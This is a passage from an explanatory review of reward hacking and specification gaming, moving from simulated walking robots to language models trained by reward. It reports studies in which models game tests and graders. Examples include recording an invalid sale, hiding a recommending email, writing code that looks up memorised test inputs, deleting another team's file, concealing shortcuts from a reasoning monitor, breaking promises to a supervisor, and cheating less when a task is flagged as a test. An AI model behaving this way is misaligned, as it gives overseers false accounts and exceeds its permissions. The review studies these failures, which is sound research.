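| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

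In the traffic and insulin tasks, penalising the situations the agent visited achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement available from training on the true reward, compared with 11 per cent in the epidemic task. For each method, these figures use the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which a designer would not have.

Liu and colleagues, who train against the least favourable true reward with correlation r, replace this bound with the exact worst case. With the proxy R̃ scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the objective becomes

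$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde R] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\Vert\mu_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde R]^2}$$

For the numbers above, this guarantees an improvement of 0.14 instead of 0.125. The guarantee is higher because the policy has to visit new situations to improve the proxy at all, and the new formula does not penalise that part of the change.

The correlation r is still unknown, so Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case score. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. The correlation also places no limit on how bad things could be in situations that the reference policy never visits. The penalty for entering them is infinite in principle, but a neural network has to estimate it. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method had trained this network too little, so its policies still entered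 such situations. Their scoring leaves out the runs in which this happened and separately reports the share of time spent in such situations, so the worst-case scores omit some of the least predictable behaviour.

Neither team tested a walking robot. The nearest equivalent in locomotion is a learned style reward, which discourages movements unlike those in the recordings.

### Objections to limits

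Laidlaw and colleagues object that constrained learning "simply shifts the difficulty" from designing a reward to specifying constraints. That shift is often worthwhile for hardware limits, since a motor's torque limit is on its data sheet. It helps less with how a robot moves, since there is no similar reference for values such as how long a foot should stay in the air.

An agent can also satisfy a constraint in a way that defeats its purpose. On the real course, the main version of Solo-12 often stood in front of the stairs instead of crossing them sideways, which broke no safety limit, and it succeeded in 42.5 per cent of attempts. When Chane-Sane and colleagues added a constraint to follow the commanded speed, success rose to 85 per cent, but the robot exceeded its torque limit six times as often. The hackability theorem also applies to constrained policies. It requires only that a policy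 can change slightly in any direction and stay within its limits, which is possible when the policy meets them with room to spare.

The most serious objection to reference policies is that they may exclude good new behaviour along with bad. Suppose the reference earns 10 on the proxy, a truly better policy earns 14 at a distance of 4 from the reference, and an exploit earns 30 at a distance of 10. The better policy beats the reference only if the penalty per unit of distance is below 1, but it beats the exploit only if the penalty is above about 2.7, so no penalty makes it the best of the three.

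In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested how often some penalty strength worked in four small grid worlds, with ten training runs each and several measures of distance from the reference policy. In one world, no penalty strength worked in any run. In another, some strength worked in 40 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the distance measure. In a tomato-watering task, the figure was 0 to 30 per cent, although Laidlaw and colleagues had improved greatly on their reference policy in a version of the same task. The choice of reference policy may explain the difference.

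Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that needs no reference policy. Before learning from a surprising experience, the program trains one copy of the agent with it and one without, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the agent's current estimate of its return. The method matched training on the true reward in all seven of their tasks. But it needs early experience free of exploits, and they acknowledge that it would not have prevented the boat's exploit in CoastRunners, because the agent would already have learned to value the targets.

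### A fair comparison

No published experiment compares limits and reward terms at equal tuning effort. A fair comparison would use one robot, one learning algorithm and one list of quantities, such as torque, sliding and foot clearance. Three versions would treat these quantities as penalties, barrier terms or constraints, with every excess divided by its limit so that differences in units don't affect the comparison. A fourth version would use a reference policy. Each version would get the same number of training runs for tuning, preferably by automatic search to reduce experimenter bias. The experimenters would then fix the settings, train on new random seeds and a second robot, and ask people who don't know which version they are watching to rate the gaits.

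Constraints would probably help most with keeping torque within bounds and transferring to the second robot. There is less reason to expect them to improve the gait, since in *LoComposition* the energy term did that and the gait constraints hindered it.

One more run would separate the two possible benefits of a constraint. The experimenters could take each limit's penalty weight from the end of constrained training and train a new policy from scratch with those weights fixed. If the new policy moves the same way as the constrained one and breaks its limits no more often, the constraint was useful for finding good weights. If it does worse, adjusting the weights during training matters in itself.

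## Is an odd gait a case of specification gaming?

Comparing returns shows whether the reward favours an odd gait, but calling the gait "gaming" also requires knowing what the designer wanted. *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its everyday example is a student who copies homework and gets the right answers without learning the material.

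An odd gait is specification gaming only if it satisfies the specified objective but misses the intended outcome. A gait that earns clearly less reward than a sensible one does not satisfy the objective very well, so it is a failure of learning rather than gaming, however strange it looks. Even a gait that earns the highest possible return is not gaming if it achieves the intended outcome.

### Causes, and the spectrum of surprising solutions

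Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment and any added rewards as part of the specification, so a specification can be wrong in several ways. The shaping rewards can be poorly designed, which is how they explain the boat in CoastRunners. Or the description of the outcome can be incomplete, as with the flipped Lego brick. A fuller description would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick, and a designer can easily forget one of these requirements.

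A reward learned from human feedback can be wrong too. In one grasping task, people judged the agent from video, and the simulated hand learned to look as if it was holding the object by hovering between the object and the camera. The last cause is a fault in the simulator. A simulated robot that had to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 such stories and sorts them into two overlapping categories, flawed rewards and environments with too few constraints. Dharna and colleagues admit that the distinction is fuzzy. In one case, agents learning to fight battles in the computer game StarCraft II left the area in which they had control. The game's own, fairly competent program then took over and fought for them. The researchers fixed this by changing the area's boundary, so Dharna and colleagues classify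 it as an environment problem. If the researchers had penalised the agents for leaving, it would have been classified as a reward problem.

A surprising solution can be a good one. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which experts at first took for a mistake and later admired. Krakovna and colleagues place this move at one end of a spectrum and the flipped brick at the other, and say they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. They add that an agent that finds a loophole is good news for someone testing whether a learning algorithm works, but bad news for someone who wants bricks stacked.

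Judgements about whether an odd gait is specification gaming are unstable, as the case of a six-legged robot shows. Its designers wanted it to have different gaits to fall back on if a leg broke, so their program searched for the fastest gait at every combination of foot contact. They assumed the robot could not walk without any foot touching the ground, but the program found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) lists this among "legitimate solutions" that exceeded expectations. Dharna and colleagues call it an exploit, along with a humanoid that fell over and glided on its hips. Lehman and Clune helped write both papers. The earlier label seems right, since the gait met the search's criteria and could be useful to a robot with damaged feet.

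### Three robots and two definitions

The table applies the definition to three kinds of behaviour, all of which score well on the reward used in training.

| Behaviour | Intended outcome reached? | Specification gaming? |
|---|---|---|
| Walks to the target with flailing arms | Yes, unless the outcome included how it walks | Only if manner was part of the intention |
| Hooks its legs together and slides | Only under the simulator's faulty physics | Yes, if the aim was walking or a gait for a real body |
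| Circles to collect bonuses | No | Yes |

The flailing robot is the difficult case. If its designer wanted it only to reach the target, it has done the job. Nor is it hacking under the formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, which requires the true reward to fall as the proxy rises. If the true reward doesn't depend on how the robot moves, it is the same for both gaits.

A mild preference for still arms is also not enough to make the gait specification gaming. The invented walker's training reward was 235 for flailing and 230 for upright walking. Suppose the true reward is the same except for a penalty on flailing. With a penalty of 0.03 per step, the true reward for flailing is 232, so flailing is still better than upright walking. With a penalty of 0.10 per step, it is 225, so switching from upright walking to flailing raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

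The two definitions can also conflict. If the designer rewards a speed of exactly 1.50, both gaits earn the same proxy reward. A designer who cares about the arms would say that the flailing robot has met the specification but missed the intention, which makes it gaming. It is not hacking in the formal sense, because flailing earns no more proxy reward than the other gait.

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking by comparing the trained policy with a reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes this definition as less strict. Under it, flailing worth 225 counts as hacking if the reference is the upright gait, but not if the reference is a stumble worth 180. Someone who reports that a gait "hacked" its reward should therefore say which definition they used and what they took the true reward to be.

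Krakovna and colleagues argue that the real problem with the sliding robot is a "failure of abstraction", in which the designer assumed something false about the physics, rather than the bug itself. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar case. Simulated soft robots shrank to a few cells, which made the simulator take longer time steps. Their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps, and the simulator's corrective push made the robots vibrate across the floor.

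A more accurate physics simulation would have stopped those robots, but not the creatures that Karl Sims evolved in 1994. Sims selected them for average speed over ten seconds, and they grew tall and rigid and fell over. The falling was physically realistic, so the fault was in the measure. Sims corrected it by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

Circling for bonuses counts as specification gaming however the agent moves, because the agent never does the task. Dharna and colleagues give a more recent example from NetHack, a dungeon game whose goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom level and carry it out. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points.

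### Whether harmless artifacts matter

A harmless artifact is worth taking seriously partly because it is easy to notice and may reveal a fault that can't be seen in the scores. Lehman and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in mid-air. It turned its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, so that inertia swung the whole arm round. The arm reached the target, but training took five times as long as before. When the researchers watched the movement, they found that a change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor.

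The way an agent achieves its goal may also start to matter later. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a car rewarded only for progress, which may accelerate and brake harshly on the way to its destination. This is harmless in a simulator but unpleasant for a passenger. Similarly, a gait like the robot dog's vibration may become a problem when it has to run on real motors.

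However, a designer who treats every oddity as gaming will penalise some good solutions. Lehman and colleagues report an experiment in which small two-wheeled robots had to drive towards a light. The textbook design steers smoothly, but many of the evolved robots spun their way there in loops. A penalty for this seemingly wasteful turning would have removed the better controller. The spinning controller was more robust to differences between individual robots, got stuck in corners less often, and still worked at speeds at which the textbook design could not correct its course in time.

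Experts, too, mistake unusual behaviour for poor play. The poker program Libratus sometimes bet many times the size of the pot, a habit that strong players associated with weak players. After Libratus beat top professionals in 2017, they adopted the tactic.

Knox and colleagues object that the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" unfairly blame the agent for correctly optimising a flawed objective, and they prefer to speak of loopholes. If the terms cover both flailing arms and abandoned races, readers also can't tell from them whether the agent completed the task.

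The argument against calling every odd gait specification gaming is stronger than the argument for ignoring odd gaits. A designer can record flailing arms as an artifact, look for the cause, and keep the word "gaming" for behaviour that misses the intended outcome. Whether to penalise the flailing is a separate decision, which should depend on whether it does harm, for instance to the motors or to people nearby.

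### Misalignment from shaping and from trial and error

It also helps to ask how the reward came to favour the wrong thing. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a talk on reward design, calls a reward aligned if it ranks outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, as the people concerned would. Knox then separates three sources of misalignment, which are shaping, trial-and-error design and discounting. (Discounting can hide consequences. With ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 23 seconds away counts for a tenth of its value.)

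Misalignment by shaping comes from a reward term that favours a way of doing the task instead of its result. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on learned driving and found such terms in at least 13. The designers of one car, which was rewarded for staying near the centre of the track, acknowledged that it kept to the centre even where a better line was available. This artifact is much like an odd gait, and it has an identifiable cause. The habit should disappear if the designer removes the term and retrains the agent.

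In a survey of 24 expert practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error, adjusting it until the behaviour looked right. Such a reward may suit only the length of training used while it was being adjusted. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer once they have settled on a reward, so an artifact could first appear in the final run. In that case, no single term in the reward need be responsible.

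Tuning by eye can also remove the visible symptom and leave the reward badly wrong. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, probably because the designers had tuned them away. They then compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Of the nine rewards they could check, seven gave the crashing car the higher undiscounted return. In a simplified version from the talk, the moving car earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 for crashing, a total of 3, while the parked car earns 0. The other two rewards gave the parked car a higher return than a car certain to crash, but even the stricter one would give driving a higher return than staying parked for a driver who crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American teenager.

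Knox recommends writing an aligned reward first, keeping any shaping in a separate function, and plotting both the shaped and unshaped returns during training. These plots would help considerably in deciding whether an odd gait is specification gaming. If the shaped return rises while the unshaped return falls, the agent is sacrificing task performance to collect the extra reward.

Knox and colleagues do accept trial and error when the designer is tuning a separate shaping function, or when watching the agent changes the designer's understanding of the task. The second exception matters for gaits because few people who ask for a walking robot have a view on its arms until they see them flail. The designer may therefore form an intention about how the robot should walk only after training. Adding a posture term at that point is reasonable, but the first robot was not gaming the designer's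 intention, because the designer did not yet have one about gait.

### Testing whether artifacts predict worse failures

Existing lists of specification gaming cannot show whether a harmless artifact is an early sign of something worse. As Osei notes, researchers have mostly catalogued these cases after stumbling on them. They have had no reason to list odd gaits that never led to harm, or bad rewards that produced normal-looking behaviour.

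The driving rewards belong to the second group, and so does another NetHack task, in which the agent has to find the Oracle, a character several levels down. Earlier learning methods had found no loophole in its reward. Dharna and colleagues report that an agent trained with a stronger method succeeded 40 per cent of the time, mostly without leaving the first level. The agent ate a mould that makes the player hallucinate, so that monsters kept changing their appearance, and the program counted a success when a monster beside the agent looked like the Oracle. Normal behaviour from a weak learner is therefore poor evidence that a reward is sound, but it is still an open question whether odd behaviour is good evidence that a reward is unsound.

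In a direct test, different people could write about 50 rewards for the same robot. Each designer would state the intended outcome in advance, including any requirements for how the robot should move. The experimenters would train a small network on each reward, and people who had not seen the rewards would rate how odd the gaits looked. The experimenters would then train larger networks for longer and count falls, missed targets and damaged motors, on unfamiliar terrain and on a real robot. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) takes a similar approach with language models, measuring gaming in deployment separately from reward hacking in training, across eight settings.

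Artifacts would help predict these failures if the rewards that produced the oddest early gaits led to more failures, even among robots that initially did the task equally well. The kind of artifact should also matter, because stronger training favours an odd gait over a sensible one only if the odd gait earns more reward.

Even a clear correlation between odd gaits and later failures could arise just because careless designers write rewards that are bad in several ways at once. To check, the experimenters could add a posture term to half of the rewards that produced odd gaits and repeat the later tests. If the arms stop flailing but the robots fail just as often, the flailing was only a symptom, and a designer who removes it loses a useful warning.

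## Do shaped rewards cause the same artifacts in language models?

Developers train language models partly with the same policy-gradient methods used for simulated walkers, and the models also pick up unwanted habits. Some of these habits come from rewards for style, much as a crouch can come from a reward for balance, and others come from the task reward itself.

### How reward training works for text

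A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of human writing. Developers then usually train it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and after that they train it by reward. In reward training, the state is the text so far, each action adds one token, and an episode is a whole answer. A grader scores the finished answer, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely.

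Some graders check correctness, for instance by running tests on a program the model has written. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For qualities that no program can check, developers use either a reward model (a second network trained on people's preferences) or another language model acting as judge. Scores for length, format or personality correspond to the style terms in a walker's reward. They are meant to change which answer is best, so potential-based shaping cannot replace them.

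Even a tiny style score can have a large effect. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates several answers to the same question and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from its score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight answers is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the right answer's advantage is 2.65. If all eight are right and one also gets a style bonus of 0.05, that answer's advantage is still 2.65, because the division removes the scale of the scores. On questions that a model nearly always gets right, style scores therefore determine most of the advantages.

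### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case of a style reward going wrong. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After users complained in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI searched its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but this didn't look alarming at the time.

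The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced most of it to "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions called for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explain some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it. Using its coding agent, Codex, the company compared outputs from reward training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. This test is similar to the return test for gaits because it compares the scores of two behaviours on one task. However, it covers only one term of the reward, and the percentage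 doesn't show how large the score differences were.

Training applied that reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet creature words also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion. This is not very surprising, because the same network produces both kinds of answer. To use invented figures, if training triples the network's general tendency to write "goblin", a rate of 2 per cent under the Nerdy instructions becomes 6 per cent, and a rate of 0.03 per cent elsewhere becomes 0.09 per cent. The habit still looks like a quirk of the Nerdy personality because the word remains much rarer elsewhere, even though its use has tripled there too.

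OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers use a model's own outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Once the reward has made a tic more common, more of those examples contain it, and fine-tuning on them strengthens the tic without any further reward. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further searches found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The loop is plausible, but OpenAI describes no training run without the reused outputs, so it is unknown how much of the spread the loop caused. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reward training, which might answer part of the question.

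OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

The crouching humanoid from the slope experiments makes a good comparison, because its designers had also added a term for a sensible purpose.

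| Step | Crouching humanoid | Goblin habit |
|---|---|---|
| Added reward | Balance | A nerdy, playful style |
| What earned it | A low body | Metaphors with creatures |
| Effect on the task | Finished the track, but slowly | Usually harmless |
| Evidence for the cause | Body rose when the designers removed the term | Term scored creature versions higher on the same tasks |
| Spread | Stayed in one policy | Reached other personalities and later models |

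The two cases match well in the first four rows, and the goblins clearly support the view that added rewards change which behaviour gets the most reward. The cases differ in the last row. Retraining a walker from random parameters removes the old gait along with the old policy, but a language model's habits can survive in the examples used to train its successor.

Filtering those examples may not be enough. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits, such as confusion about the date, that Google's Gemini had acquired from supervised fine-tuning. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the trait, but dropping the prompts altogether did not. Similarly, answers that don't mention goblins might still pass on a fondness for them.

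### Length bias and a misplaced penalty

Long-windedness is a more common artifact than goblins. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on the reasoning model of that name, found that the model's learned graders scored longer answers above better short ones, whatever the quality of the reasoning. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that standard GRPO training for chat quality doubled the average answer from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a benchmark of open-ended questions. The paper's method rescales the reward to discourage length. With it, the average answer stayed at 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so the model could improve without writing longer answers.

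Rescaling the score has an advantage over subtracting a length penalty. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the designer subtracts 0.1 for every 100 tokens. A right answer of 1,200 tokens then scores −0.2, and a wrong answer of 100 tokens scores −0.1. The model does better by giving up quickly, just as the invented walker did better by standing still once its effort penalty was too large. If the designer instead multiplies the score by a positive factor that shrinks with length, the wrong answer still scores 0 and the right one scores above it.

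*MiniMax-M1* reports that corrections made before training often failed, so the team monitored length bias during training and recalibrated the grader whenever the model began to exploit that bias. This fits the general account of imperfect rewards, in which a grader's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers that training will find. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that fixes aimed at a single bias redirect the optimisation pressure, so correcting one bias may just move the problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) is also about biases that persist in reward models.

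A penalty can remove the signs of a behaviour without removing the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Words related to hacking became 61 per cent less common in that reasoning, but the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, according to a passage of Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a comparable run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

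### Gaming without any shaping

Models also game task rewards as plain as a test of whether code works. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* tested leading models, mostly from 2025, in eight settings where an unintended action scored well. In one, a model acting as a salesperson could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, the model had to complete a list of tasks, but the file describing one task was empty and the checking program checked only the format of the answers. In a third, a model acting as an email assistant could hide a message recommending a better assistant. Two other settings gave the model a programming problem with one incorrect test.

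Every model gamed the specification at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least often. To find out whether reward training was responsible, the researchers compared four open models before and after reward training for reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in all four, by 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 43 per cent in non-coding settings and 301 per cent in coding settings, which resemble much of what these models trained on.

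Some of that increase is probably due to greater ability, since the earlier models had trouble getting far enough to cheat in the more complicated settings. The researchers also could not tell how much came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that training produces. More reasoning at the time of use had only a weak effect. All the models gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped in three of six cases, and the two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning.

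Telling a model not to use a particular exploit lowered the rate of gaming for all but one model, whose rate was already low. The instruction brought gaming close to zero in the sales setting but helped less with the faulty tests. In real use, a developer would have to know about an exploit before telling the model not to use it, and designers of walkers have the same problem with penalties and constraints.

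*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured gaming in much larger programming jobs, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agent works against visible tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests check the same features in combination, and the difference between the two pass rates measures gaming. Every agent could pass nearly all the visible tests. The gap at the 90th percentile of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. In one extreme case, an agent asked for a compiler wrote 2,900 lines of code that looked up memorised test inputs.

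Stronger models had smaller gaps on *SpecBench*, whereas larger networks did more harm in several of the traffic tasks studied by Pan and colleagues. The two results may not conflict, because the *SpecBench* gap includes honest failures as well as gaming. An agent that tries to make its features work together and can't will pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, just as an agent that memorised the answers would. Stronger models probably have smaller gaps partly because they are better programmers.

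### Models that act on beliefs about the grader

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) uses the boat that circled for points to distinguish reward hacking from reward-seeking, which means working out what would score well and acting on that. The boat was hacking without reward-seeking, because it had no concept of being scored. A model that considers faking its test results, but refrains because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without hacking, and it does the right thing only while it expects a check.

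Reward-seeking is hard to detect, because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developers behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, get round this by changing what the model believes. They fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers some harmless feature f of coding style, such as double quotation marks, and users prefer the alternative. In the other set, the preferences are the other way round. If R is the share of the model's programs that have the feature, the measure is

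$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader prefers } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{users prefer } f)$$

where logit p is log(p/(1 − p)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to set the two against each other. In early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others probably wanted the same thing.

The team applied this to four checkpoints (saved stages) from the reward training of OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the pull of the grader grew during training, while conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. However, the increase was small and uncertain on two of the four main tests.

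Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then could complete its task only by using that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise: documents say grader rewards completion | Broke promise: documents say grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The experiment shows that the late checkpoint's honesty had come to depend heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The documents about completion did not make it dishonest, because its rate before it had read any documents was already close to 87 per cent.

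It is uncertain whether this happens to reward-trained models in general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Perhaps Olmo's reward training was too short or too different from o3's. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that other researchers had trained to hack their rewards. On one coding feature, one of these models shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for its unmodified version. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for its unmodified version.

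### Lower cheating rates in the newest models

However, the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat very little in at least one independent set of tests. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

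OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of scenarios, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. So reward training does not have to produce a model that cheats often, though it evidently still can.

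It is harder to say how far the low rates carry over to ordinary use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task designed to elicit shortcuts, and it took one in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. On a broader benchmark from the same source, Opus 5.5 cheated about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 4.1 per cent in Gray Swan's test, so the measured rate depends heavily on the choice of scenarios.

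These results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. They concern one model on one task and don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves differently outside a test. But they do raise the possibility that a language model's behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is being tested, which a simulated walker's flailing does not. Gray Swan could check for this by running each scenario with and without cues that it is a test.

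### What human text changes

The analogy with locomotion is weakest at the start of training, because an untrained walker twitches at random while a language model starts from human writing. If the reward doesn't depend on how the model writes, the model keeps writing more or less as people do, so under-specification does less damage than in locomotion. Language models' artifacts also tend to exaggerate things people already do, such as padding an answer or using whimsical metaphors, and few look as alien as a robot dog vibrating across the floor.

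Luo and colleagues' rule for predicting stacking errors gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. With a penalty of strength β for departing from the starting model, a habit found in one answer in a thousand needs a reward advantage of about 6.9β to reach half of all answers. A habit found in one answer in a billion needs about 20.7β, and training would probably never sample it. Goblins had a head start because people already write about them. Simulated bodies can get a similar head start, as they did from Merel and colleagues' recorded poses and Xing and colleagues' controller data.

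Human text gives only limited protection. As models have improved, their written reasoning has increasingly drifted into odd and seemingly nonsensical language. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) proves that this drift can be unbounded under RLVR but not under supervised fine-tuning. In the paper's experiments, drift arose when the model had to learn something that training could not draw out of the original model. Such a model is more like an untrained walker, because it has to find a new way to do the task and the reward depends only on the result.

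Koller also proves that limiting the drift always limits the expected reward. The amount of reward lost to a given limit presumably varies with the task.
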